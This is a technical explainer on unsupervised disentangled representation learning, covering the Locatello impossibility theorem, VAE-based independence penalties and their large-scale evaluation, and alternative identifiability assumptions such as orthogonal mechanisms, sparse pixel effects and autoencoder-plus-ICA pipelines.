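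- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u in the support of z.

The support is the set of values that z can take. Because f is bijective, it maps different values of z to different outputs and so loses no information. The condition on the derivatives means that every coordinate of f(z) changes with every factor, except perhaps on a set of points with zero volume, so the factors are completely entangled in f(z). The other condition gives f(z) the same joint distribution as z, so the coordinates of f(z) are independent too.

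The proof uses the same three steps as the uniform example, but in d dimensions and with an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) in step 2. By the chain rule, ∂fi/∂uj equals Aij times positive factors from the changes of shape, so every derivative is non-zero if A has no zero entries. The 30° rotation works because its entries are ±0.50 and 0.87, but a 90° rotation has zero entries and does not. To get infinitely many functions, Locatello and colleagues use the reflections A = I − 2vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1. They define v using a number α between 0 and 0.5 so that A has no zero entries. In two dimensions, α = 0.25 gives a matrix with rows (0.50, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.50).

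Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown that independence does not identify nonlinearly mixed factors. They see their new contribution as the explicit construction of two sets of factors that are completely entangled with each other, which connects the earlier result to the usual definition of disentanglement.

### Why more data cannot settle the question

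Suppose z1 is an object's position and z2 its colour, both uniform, and two programs produce pictures of the object. The first draws z at random and paints the object at position z1 in colour z2. The second draws a pair w = (w1, w2) from the same uniform distribution, computes z = f⁻¹(w), and then paints in the same way. In the second program, the factors are w1 and w2. They are independent, and changing either one changes both the object's position and its colour.

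Since f⁻¹(w) has the same distribution as z, the two programs produce every collection of pictures with the same probability. Any method that uses only the pictures, including a VAE or ICA, therefore cannot distinguish the two programs, and the representation it learns cannot be disentangled for both. A representation with one coordinate for position and one for colour is disentangled for the first program but completely entangled for the second, and the reverse is true of a representation with coordinates w1 and w2.

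As in the coin-toss world, we cannot tell the two programs apart using anything computed from the pictures alone, whether a measure of fit or a test of independence. This is still true if both programs add noise to the pictures in the same way. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that the problem remains even with infinite data. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a method as simple as copying the labels of the nearest known examples can approach the best possible answer as the data grow.

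Independence does not justify people's natural preference for calling position and colour the real factors and w1 and w2 contrived, though that preference may well be right. In the second program, position is itself a complicated mixture of w1 and w2.

### What the theorem does not rule out

Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible when the generator can be any function from factors to data, including one that first undoes a swirl. Summaries of the theorem often omit this condition. When the mixing must be linear, the alternative generator is usually excluded, because a linear map combined with f⁻¹ is no longer linear unless the factors are Gaussian. The theorem therefore does not contradict Comon's.

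The theorem also shows only that bad solutions exist, not how often training finds them. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method could exploit, and they trained thousands of networks to test this. The theorem does establish that success needs inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must have a built-in preference for certain solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions match the true factors. A decoder that draws directly from position and colour is arguably simpler than one that must first undo a swirl, so a network that favours simple decoders might well find position and colour. Both decoders start from independent factors, so that success would come from the network's preference for simplicity and from the way the pictures were made.

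Buchholz and colleagues proved that requiring the mixing to preserve volumes is not enough to make the factors identifiable. The uniform example shows why, since the swirl preserves areas. Other restrictions do work. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves identifiability for a class of generators in which different factors change the data in perpendicular directions. *Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) proves it for certain generators made of linear pieces, with factors drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the two are compatible, because the result depends on the kind of extra assumption that the theorem shows to be necessary.

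The theorem formally covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues use the Darmois construction to show more broadly that, when the observations are separate draws from one fixed distribution, assumptions about the factors' joint distribution are not enough on their own to identify the factors.

That condition on the observations matters because many real datasets have more structure. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, limits the 1999 result to data without temporal structure, which excludes data such as video. Several related datasets can also help, because f has to be tuned to the distribution of the factors. Suppose a second collection of pictures shows objects only in the right half of the frame, with colours as before. Position and colour are still independent there, but w1 and w2 are not. The missing half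 of the frame corresponds to a region with a slanting, curved edge in the (w1, w2) square, so the range of w2 now depends on w1.

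## Does training a network for independent coordinates disentangle it?

Independence cannot identify nonlinearly mixed factors, but training for it might still find them, because real images and networks may be less difficult than the worst case in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues. From 2017 onwards, researchers tried to find the factors with VAE variants that penalise dependence between coordinates. The penalties mostly lowered that dependence, but single coordinates still did not reliably follow single factors, and the random seed affected the outcome about as much as the choice of method.

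### Where independence enters the objective

The VAE objective subtracts a penalty, KL(q(r | x) ‖ p(r)), from a reward for good reconstruction. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, treated this penalty as a limit on capacity. They asked for the best reconstruction that keeps the KL term below some ceiling ε. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the ceiling into a price, which gives

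E[log p(x | r)] − β KL(q(r | x) ‖ p(r)).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues guessed that a higher β would force the network to find the most efficient code for the data, and that this code would be disentangled if the data had independent factors. They had no formula for the right β, and suggested choosing it with a score computed from labelled factors or by inspecting images. Their illustrations use 5 for pictures of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They also warned that independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled, and gave PCA and ICA as examples.

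Raising β makes reconstructions worse. *Disentangling by Factorising* traced the trade-off to the mutual information I(x; r), which β penalises along with everything else. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took the penalty apart further. Write q(r) for the distribution of the noisy coordinates over the whole dataset and q(rj) for that of coordinate j alone. Since p(r) is a product, we can multiply and divide by q(r) and by the product of the q(rj) to get

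log [q(r | x) / p(r)] = log [q(r | x) / q(r)] + log [q(r) / ∏ q(rj)] + Σ log [q(rj) / p(rj)].

Averaging over images and noise turns each logarithm into an information measure:

average KL(q(r | x) ‖ p(r)) = I(x; r) + TC(r) + Σ KL(q(rj) ‖ p(rj)).

TC(r), the total correlation, is the only term that measures dependence between coordinates. The final sum keeps the distribution of each individual coordinate close to a standard Gaussian. The successors of the β-VAE put extra weight only on TC(r).

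| Method | Weight on I(x; r) | Weight on TC(r) | Weight on single-coordinate terms | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | none |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | none |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | none |
| DIP-VAE-I | 1 | 1 | 1 | on the covariance of the means |
| DIP-VAE-II | 1 | 1 | 1 | on the covariance of the noisy coordinates |

### Three ways to penalise dependence

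*Disentangling by Factorising* introduced FactorVAE, which subtracts γ·TC(r) from the VAE objective. Computing the total correlation exactly would take a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so FactorVAE estimates it with a classifier. It encodes a batch of images and shuffles each coordinate separately across the batch, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but removes the dependence between coordinates. The classifier D learns to tell the original lists of coordinates from the shuffled ones, and the average of log [D/(1 − D)] over the originals estimates the total correlation. The encoder is trained to reduce this estimate. The estimate was consistently too low, but the true total correlation still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ.

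The main test used dSprites, a set of 737,280 small images of white shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. FactorVAE's best average score was about 0.82 out of 1, against 0.73 for the β-VAE at a similar reconstruction error. Both methods could find position and size but did poorly on orientation and shape. *Disentangling by Factorising* calls low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for disentangling independent factors. An encoder that ignores the image and outputs pure noise has a total correlation of zero, and so does one that encodes information in only one coordinate.

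The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues has an equivalent objective but estimates q(r) from the current batch with a weighting formula, so it needs no classifier. Removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference to their results, which suggested that the weight on total correlation was what mattered. Their strongest evidence came from training at many values of β, with 40 random starts each. Values of β that gave lower average total correlation also gave higher average disentanglement scores. But scores varied widely between runs, and at the β they selected, roughly half of the runs could still score poorly.

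Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, used a simpler penalty in the DIP-VAE. They wanted q(r) to match p(r) as a whole, found this distance hard to compute, and settled for matching covariances. If μ(x) is the mean that the encoder computes for image x, then

Cov(r) = average noise variance + Cov(μ).

The noise is independent across coordinates, so the first term is diagonal and all correlation between coordinates comes from the means. DIP-VAE-I pushes Cov(μ) towards the identity matrix, and DIP-VAE-II does the same with Cov(r). Neither method penalizes dependence between uncorrelated coordinates, such as a and a² in the earlier example.

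### Twelve thousand networks

Each of these papers reported an improvement over its predecessors, usually on a few datasets and with its own settings. Locatello and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions. They added a sixth method, the AnnealedVAE of Burgess and colleagues, which holds the KL term near a target that rises during training so that the network can learn factors gradually. They trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 networks. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. All the networks had ten coordinates and the same architecture, optimiser and batch size, and they fixed the design in advance.

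Four of the datasets were existing collections with known factors: dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D. The other three were harder versions of dSprites, with randomly coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The labels were used only after training, to compute six disentanglement scores for each network.

### Independent samples, dependent means

Locatello and colleagues first checked whether the penalties made the coordinates independent. They encoded 10,000 images, fitted a Gaussian to the encodings, and computed its total correlation, which for two coordinates with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation generally fell for the noisy samples but generally rose for the means, which people use as the representation after training.

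The explanation lies in the noise. Suppose that z1 and z2 are independent with variance 1, and that the first coordinate has mean μ1 = z1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The second coordinate mostly follows z2 but contains a trace of z1, and its noise brings its total variance to 1. In this made-up example, a strong penalty nearly switches the second coordinate off:

| Penalty | Mean of second coordinate | Its noise variance | TC of samples | TC of means |
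|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.9 z2 + 0.1 z1 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Strong | 0.02 z2 + 0.05 z1 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

Under the strong penalty, the second coordinate is almost pure noise, so its samples contain almost no information about the first. Its mean, which excludes the noise, is a faint signal that is mostly z1. Because correlation ignores scale, the correlation between the two coordinates' means is still 0.93. Standardising the means before using them would amplify the faint signal into a second, slightly distorted copy of z1.

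*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme case in which the second mean is exactly a tenth of the first. The total correlation of the means is then infinite, while that of the samples is about 0.005. They also proved more generally that if the means are jointly Gaussian and the noise stays between fixed limits, the total correlation of the samples has an upper bound that does not depend on how strongly the means are correlated. Penalizing only the samples therefore does not guarantee that the means have low total correlation. They added a penalty on the noise variance, which makes the samples resemble the means, and in their experiments this made the total correlation of the means much lower. But independent means can still be entangled, as they were in the coin-toss encoder.

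*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), an extended study of more than 14,000 networks, examined exceptions to this pattern. FactorVAE's samples had low total correlation on most datasets, but a stronger penalty did not lower it further. DIP-VAE-I's means always had low total correlation, as expected, because its objective drives the covariances towards zero and the Gaussian fitted to estimate total correlation detects only covariances. But the mutual information between DIP-VAE-I's coordinates rose as its penalty grew.

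### How much depends on the random seed

All six methods produced a wide range of disentanglement scores. The ranges overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently better than the others across datasets and metrics. Locatello and colleagues tried to predict each network's score from its settings. Guessing the average score for the network's method explained 37% of the variance on average. Using both the method and the penalty strength explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed.

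These shares depend partly on the experiment's design. A wider range of penalty strengths would have given strength a larger share, and the experimenters acknowledge that some methods might have done better with values they did not try. The seed's share is harder to attribute to the design, because networks that differ only in their seed have the same objective, data and architecture. In many cases a lucky run with a poor penalty strength beat an unlucky run with a good one.

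We would expect this if the objective leaves the axes largely undetermined and accidents of training help settle them. But VAE axes line up with factors more often than randomly rotated axes would, for reasons related to the form of the models' noise and architecture, so the axes are not purely accidental.

Variation between random seeds also helps reconcile the study with the result of Chen and colleagues, who found a strong link between total correlation and disentanglement. They compared averages over 40 runs at each penalty strength, on two datasets. A penalty can raise average disentanglement even if the result for any single network remains unpredictable, which matters because anyone who needs a representation has to use a single network.

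### Picking a good network without labels

The spread matters more because people can't simply train 50 networks and keep the best. All the disentanglement scores require labelled factors or control over the process that makes the images, and someone who had either could use it in training. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a network without labels.

No penalty strength worked well everywhere. The reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and the total correlation can all be computed from the images alone, but none of them consistently identified the good networks. Some correlated with some scores on some datasets, without a clear pattern.

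They also tested whether settings chosen on a labelled dataset carry over to another. Each trial took a random seed, dataset and score, and found the method and strength that did best there. It then ran the winning settings against a randomly chosen network, with a new seed. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random choice this often:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
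|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties count as successes, so random choice would score slightly above 50%. Tuning helps a lot when one has labels for the dataset and score of interest, but most of the advantage disappears when either changes. The extended study gave nearly the same figures, with 81.9% in the best case and 52.7% when both changed. Settings transferred well, however, from dSprites to its randomly coloured version, which contains the same shapes in the same positions. Even if settings transferred perfectly, the choice of seed would still be random.

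### Does disentanglement help later learning?

Much of the interest in disentanglement comes from the hope that it makes later learning easier. For instance, Higgins and colleagues expected knowledge about one factor to carry over to new combinations of the others. A classifier that has learned to identify shape from one coordinate should still work when the colour is unfamiliar.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to predict the factors from the representation, using either logistic regression, which takes weighted sums of the coordinates, or gradient-boosted trees, which combine many simple tests on single coordinates. They then divided the accuracy after training on 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000. If the claim is right, more disentangled representations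 should have higher ratios.

Higher scores did not reliably go with higher ratios. Most scores did correlate with accuracy itself on the dSprites variants and to some extent on Shapes3D, but the correlation was weak or absent on other datasets such as Cars3D. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because some scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains, and more information would improve accuracy however the coordinates were arranged.

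The ratio is a crude measure too. A representation that gives only 20% accuracy at both sample sizes scores a perfect 1. Locatello and colleagues noticed this in the extended study, where some AnnealedVAE networks looked efficient on the *Scream* images because they did badly at both sizes. The extended study also found a partial exception to the negative result. On Shapes3D, boosted trees trained on 100 examples did better with networks that scored higher on two of the measures. That makes sense, since a tree that tests one coordinate at a time benefits from having a factor on one coordinate, whereas logistic regression can undo a rotation.

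Locatello and colleagues urged caution about their negative finding. Their networks rarely disentangled the factors well, so the experiment gave little evidence about how a properly disentangled representation would perform, and networks trained with some labels might produce different results. They had also tested usefulness only by predicting every factor, which depends mainly on whether the representation contains the information. Other tasks depend on how the coordinates divide that information.

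Results on tasks of this other kind have been more favourable. In the extended study, Locatello and colleagues describe work by van Steenkiste and colleagues (2019) on abstract visual reasoning, and find compelling its evidence that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed. They also cite work from 2019 on fairness, in which disentanglement helped to limit the influence of an unrecorded sensitive attribute on predictions. Both benefits are specific to their tasks. Several earlier projects had used β-VAEs successfully in later learning, but Locatello and colleagues doubt that anyone has shown disentanglement to be the reason. A β-VAE also compresses its input and discards detail, which could help later learning whether or not its axes line up with the underlying factors.

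### Newer methods on the same images

The protocol of the 2019 study is still in use. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), for example, trains without labels on Cars3D and Shapes3D, with ten coordinates and ten seeds per setting, and uses the true factors only for evaluation.

The older methods have not performed well when retested. Galperin and Köthe retrained the β-TCVAE at a setting from the literature, with six seeds on dSprites and four on Shapes3D. They report three measures, each with a maximum of 1. The FactorVAE score tests whether the coordinate that varies least identifies the factor the experimenter held fixed. DCI disentanglement is high if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor, and the mutual information gap (MIG) is high if one coordinate carries much more information about a factor than any other coordinate does.

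| β-TCVAE, retrained in 2026 | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The second and third columns show that most factors were still spread over several coordinates or shared a coordinate with other factors, although the first column alone might suggest that the problem was nearly solved.

Galperin and Köthe's method uses invertible networks and ranks the coordinates by their entropy, a measure of how much each one varies. On dSprites, the entropies dropped sharply after the fifth coordinate in all four runs, which matches the dataset's five true factors. On Shapes3D, which has six factors, the drop came after the seventh or eighth coordinate. PCA showed no such drop on either dataset. Finding the right number of coordinates is an advance over PCA, but each coordinate could still mix several factors.

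Choosing the settings remains a weak point. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) trains one network to work at 500 values of β between 0 and 1 and picks the β that scores best on each dataset (0.57 for Cars3D, 0.42 for Shapes3D and 0.56 for MPI3D). This selection apparently needs labels even though training doesn't, because the scores depend on the true factors.

The largest recent gains come from flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into images through a continuous series of small changes. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) used it to reach a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI score of 0.710 on MPI3D-toy, a synthetic version of the robotic-arm images. The best VAE in the comparison scored 0.410 and 0.300, and the best generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator, scored 0.523 and 0.318. The flow-matching method also had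 the highest average DCI score on Cars3D and Shapes3D.

Diffusion models, which also build images gradually from noise, came much closer, and some matched it on the FactorVAE score. So a good part of the improvement over VAEs probably comes from the generator and how the representation feeds into it. The paper attributes the rest to a design that encourages each part of the representation to align with a factor. These gains are compatible with the impossibility theorem and are not evidence that a stronger independence penalty would have achieved the same.

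## What besides independence can line up the axes?

Independence does not determine the axes, so a method that recovers the factors must rely on another assumption. Researchers have tried assuming that different factors change the data in perpendicular directions, that they change different parts of the data, that the mixing function roughly preserves distances, or that the data comes with extra information, such as time stamps or matched pairs. Each of these assumptions can exclude the swirled generators used in the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, but different assumptions can pick different axes for the same pictures.

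Two numbers determine each picture of a single white bar in a row of black pixels, and there are several ways to choose them. When the bar changes slightly, only the pixels at its two edges change. The table shows how the brightness of the left-edge and right-edge pixels changes when one number increases a little and the other stays fixed.

| Coordinates | Effect of the first | Effect of the second | Dot product | Non-zero entries |
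|---|---|---|---|---|
| left edge, right edge | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| centre, half-width | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| left edge, width | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |

Each bracketed pair is a column of the decoder's Jacobian, the array of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every coordinate. Two columns are orthogonal (perpendicular) if their dot product is 0. The columns for left edge and width are not orthogonal, because sliding the bar to the right and widening it in that direction both brighten the same pixel.

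### How a VAE's noise favours perpendicular effects

VAEs encourage orthogonal columns without anyone having planned it. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, start from the fact that the VAE's ideal objective has no preferred rotation, because its Gaussian reference distribution is round. But in practice the encoder adds separate, uncorrelated noise to each coordinate, which programmers probably chose because it is easy to compute. This "diagonal" noise breaks the symmetry, as follows:

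1. Noise of variance σj² in coordinate j moves the decoded picture back and forth along column cj. On average it adds ‖cj‖²σj² to the squared reconstruction error.
2. The KL penalty charges for precision. For each coordinate in use it contains the term −½ log σj², so a fixed penalty fixes the product of the noise variances.
3. The cheapest way to spend this budget gives long columns little noise and short columns more. With two coordinates, the error that remains is 2‖c1‖‖c2‖σ1σ2.
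4. Rotating the coordinates changes the lengths of the columns but not the area of the parallelogram they span. The product of the lengths is at least as large as that area, and equals it only if the columns are perpendicular.

Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), which are nearly perpendicular. With the product of the noise variances set to 1, the lowest error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the coordinates by 45° changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest error to 52.4. A small rotation from the original coordinates that makes the columns exactly perpendicular would lower the error to about 23.2.

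Rolínek and colleagues proved that, for nonlinear decoders, every optimum of a simplified problem has orthogonal columns at every data point. The simplification treats the decoder as linear around each point, takes the logarithm of the error caused by noise, and assumes that each coordinate is either precise or switched off. In their experiments, the loss matched this last assumption closely for more than 90% of training.

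Allen (2024), in *Unpicking Data at the Seams*, gives a shorter route to the same conclusion, which builds on earlier work. If the noise is small and the pixel errors are Gaussian with variance s², the best noise covariance Σ for a given picture satisfies approximately

Σ⁻¹ = I + JᵀJ / (βs²),

where J is the decoder's Jacobian at that point. The entries of JᵀJ off the diagonal are the dot products of different columns. Since the design forces Σ to be diagonal, the two sides can match only if those dot products are 0.

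To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues let the noise in different coordinates be correlated, which restores the rotational symmetry. On dSprites, the disentanglement score fell and the decoder moved away from orthogonality:

| Network | Disentanglement score (higher is better) | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, separate noise | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE, separate noise | 0.21 | 1.08 |
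| β-VAE, correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder, no noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |

Simon and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2026 with a more flexible noise distribution. Average DCI disentanglement over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. They also point to normalizing flows, invertible networks whose training, like a VAE's, pushes towards independent coordinates. Standard flows have no diagonal noise and do not usually disentangle. Together these results are good evidence that the form of the noise causes much of the disentanglement that people had credited to the independence penalty.

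The noise does not necessarily align the axes with the factors. Rolínek and colleagues describe a VAE as performing PCA locally, and like PCA, it has no unique choice of axes when two directions matter equally. Suppose the bar's two edges vary independently and by the same amount. Every rotation of the edge coordinates then has perpendicular columns of equal length, so the noise does not determine whether the axes match the edges or the centre and half-width. If instead the bar slides a long way but hardly changes width, the noise pushes the axes towards centre and half-width, whichever pair the programmer who drew the pictures had in mind.

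### Orthogonality as an assumption about the world

Gresele and colleagues treat orthogonality as an assumption about how the data arise, rather than a side effect of training. They took the idea from research on causality, where a common principle holds that the separate mechanisms of a system carry no information about one another. In a room with several speakers and microphones, for instance, nobody has tuned one speaker's position to match another's. Their version, called independent mechanism analysis, defines "independent" to mean that the columns of the mixing function's Jacobian are orthogonal, which is a condition on geometry rather than probabilities. They justify it by noting that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

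To measure departures from this assumption, they average the following quantity over the factors:

C = Σ log ‖∂f/∂zi‖ − log |det J|.

The determinant gives the volume of the box spanned by the columns, so C compares the product of the columns' lengths with that volume. C is 0 if the columns are orthogonal everywhere and positive otherwise, and reordering or relabelling the factors does not change it.

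When the true mixing function has C = 0, this measure can distinguish it from both of the standard spurious solutions. Gresele and colleagues proved that the Darmois construction has C > 0 whenever the observed variables are dependent. The solution that rotates the factors by way of a Gaussian also has C > 0, provided that the true mixing function preserves angles and the rotation does more than exchange non-Gaussian factors. The impossibility theorem still holds, because it allows generators whose columns are not orthogonal.

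If the true mixing function does not satisfy the assumption, the measure can lead to the wrong answer. In the two-lamp example from the discussion of the Darmois construction, one meter reads both lamps and the other reads only the second, so the lamps' effects on the readings are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which meet at 45°. C is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 for the true factors but averages about 0.13 for the spurious pair, which consists of total brightness and (for dimmer totals) the second lamp's share, so choosing the pair with the lower C would reject the true factors.

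How often this happens in practice depends on the mixing. Gresele and colleagues generated mixing functions from random neural networks, which violated the assumption more severely as they added layers. The true solution's C rose accordingly, but the Darmois solution's C was still typically higher. Random networks are a fairly easy test, though. The lamp example fails because one meter receives light from both lamps, and shared causes of that kind are common.

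Rejecting the known spurious solutions also falls short of proving that no others exist. Simon and colleagues supplied such a proof for a broad class of smooth mixing functions with orthogonal columns, and it covers dependent factors too. It needs two further conditions:

- **No purely joint effects.** Compare the directions in which two candidate decoders change the data. If the angle between their sets of directions varies at all, some of that variation must show up when the factors change one at a time.
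- **A full, bounded range.** Every combination of factor values must be possible, though some combinations may be much rarer than others.

The range condition identifies the factors in some cases where orthogonality does not. If each edge of the bar can take any position in its own interval, the possible pairs of edges fill a square. The possible pairs of centre and half-width then fill a diamond, so some centres cannot occur with some half-widths, and only the edges qualify as the factors.

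Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half with a penalty on C and half without. Both kinds fitted the data well, but only the penalised ones came close to the true factors, and they did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The data were built to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not show whether photographs meet its conditions. Recovery got worse with nine factors, and some runs settled on solutions that folded the space of factors over itself. An extra penalty at the boundary, which requires some knowledge of the factors' range, helped to prevent this folding. The method computes the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images.

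Simon and colleagues reply that the assumption doesn't need to be checked against a given dataset, because orthogonality is how they define a factor. This makes the theorem coherent, but the factors it defines may not be the quantities someone wants. For example, a bar's left edge and width are both reasonable quantities to want, but they are not factors under this definition, and a method built on it will return something else.

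### Factors that act on different parts of the data

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also locate independence in how factors act on the data, and drop assumptions about probabilities almost entirely. Their factors can have nearly any joint distribution, as long as each can vary a little on its own around every possible case. They point out that orthogonality without any assumption about the distribution is too weak for this purpose. Even if the mixing function preserves small distances exactly, the factors remain free to rotate, as the bar's edges do. They therefore propose stricter conditions:

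- **Separate pixels (type D).** No pixel responds to more than one factor.
- **Mutual non-inclusion (type M).** Two factors may affect some of the same pixels, but each must also affect some that the other does not.
- **A sparsity gap (type S).** The true factors give the Jacobian fewer non-zero entries than any set of directions that mixes them.
- **No interaction (type H).** In the simplest version, the picture is a sum of separate contributions, one from each factor. Higher-order versions allow limited interactions.

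The bar satisfies type D, the strictest condition, if we describe it by its edges, because each edge acts on its own pixel. It does not if we describe it by centre and half-width, because each of these acts on both pixels. The edges are also the better description by the sparsity gap, with two non-zero entries against four for centre and half-width. Orthogonality alone could not distinguish the two descriptions.

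For each condition, Matthes and colleagues prove that a decoder which reproduces the data and obeys the same condition must recover the true factors, up to reordering and changes within each factor. Types M and H need extra technical requirements. The theorem for separate pixels assumes that no factor can be split into two pieces that act on different pixels. A true factor that affected two learned factors would be split in this way, because the learned factors act on different pixels, so each true factor can affect only one learned factor.

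A swirled generator fails these conditions because each of its new factors changes everything the old ones changed, so the conditions again do not conflict with the impossibility theorem.

A factor in this framework may be a group of numbers. In a picture of several objects, one factor might be everything about one object, including its position, shape and colour. The theorem for separate pixels then covers separating the objects from each other, but not separating an object's position from its colour, because both act on the same pixels. Many benchmarks in the disentanglement literature require the second kind of separation.

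These assumptions are easier to judge than orthogonality, at least for pictures of objects, because anyone can check a photograph for violations such as shadows. Matthes and colleagues list where the assumptions fail. The separate-pixels assumption fails when there are shadows, reflections, transparency or objects that partly hide each other. Mutual non-inclusion allows considerable overlap but fails if, for example, an object is visible only through its reflection. For objects described by one number each, the sparsity gap assumption holds if less than half of each object's pixels are shared with the others. But judging the assumptions this way requires already having decided that objects are the factors, which an unsupervised method is supposed to discover.

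Training a network to meet the conditions is also difficult. The number of non-zero entries is not a smooth quantity that a network can minimise, so Matthes and colleagues instead penalised pixels that respond to several factors at once. They tested this on artificial data with two, three or five groups of factors. When the groups overlapped little, a low penalty was associated with successful recovery. As the overlap grew, training more often got stuck in poor solutions.

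### Preserving distances, then applying ICA

Nelson and colleagues treat nonlinear distortion and rotation separately. If a decoder roughly preserves distances, so that equal small steps in the representation produce changes of similar size in the output, it can't distort the factors much nonlinearly. The remaining mismatch is mainly a rotation, which linear ICA can remove if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. They therefore train an ordinary autoencoder, whiten its representation and run ICA on the result.

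The assumption is plausible for some simple pictures. When a white square slides sideways, the number of pixels that change is proportional to the distance it moves, wherever it starts. If the square's size also varies, the number of pixels changed per unit of distance depends on the size, but it stays within limits if sizes and positions are bounded.

The recipe can give statistical identifiability, meaning agreement between training runs, under the conditions given earlier: fixed final outputs and later layers that roughly preserve distances. Structural identifiability, meaning agreement with the true factors, also requires that the world's mixing function roughly preserve distances, that the true factors be independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstruct its input perfectly. Recovery is approximate, and the error shrinks as distances are better preserved. The swirled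 generators of the impossibility theorem are ruled out except to the extent that they stretch distances no more than the assumption allows.

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of networks trained separately on the same data. They first reordered the coordinates of each pair to match as well as possible. Then they used both networks' representations to find the best rotation, and measured how much of the resulting improvement ICA could achieve without comparing the two. ICA achieved 25% of it for two versions of Pythia, a small language model, 40% for two image classifiers, and up to nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of images. ICA makes separate runs more alike, but in these networks it left much of the rotation unresolved.

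Nelson and colleagues separately tested agreement with known factors by comparing their recipe with published results for specialised methods on four image datasets. The table reports modularity (one factor per coordinate), compactness (one coordinate per factor) and explicitness (how fully the representation captures the factors).

| Average over four datasets | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
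|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

A plain autoencoder followed by ICA had the best average modularity, even though the network had no disentanglement penalty. The gain from ICA varied by dataset. On Shapes3D, ICA raised modularity from 0.34 to 0.79, well above the β-TCVAE's 0.61. On MPI3D, the only one of the four datasets with photographs of a real scene, ICA raised it only from 0.42 to 0.44, below the β-TCVAE's 0.51. The comparison used the true factors to select each method's settings, so these scores are best cases that a user without labels should not expect to reach.

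The most practical result comes from cell biology. Laboratories switch off a gene in cells and photograph them to look for changes, but the images also differ between plates (the trays that hold the cells) for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the representation of OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on cell images. They then trained a classifier to tell altered cells from unaltered ones on 80% of the plates and tested it on the rest.

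A random rotation of the whitened representation is a useful control because it contains the same information as the ICA version and differs only in its axes. The AUROC column in the table gives the chance that the classifier ranks an altered sample above an unaltered one, averaged over six genes with equal weight. Guessing gives 0.5. Concentration measures how much better the most important quarter of the coordinates predicts the change than the other three quarters do.

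| Representation | AUROC | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Whitened, random rotation | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.73 | 0.39 |

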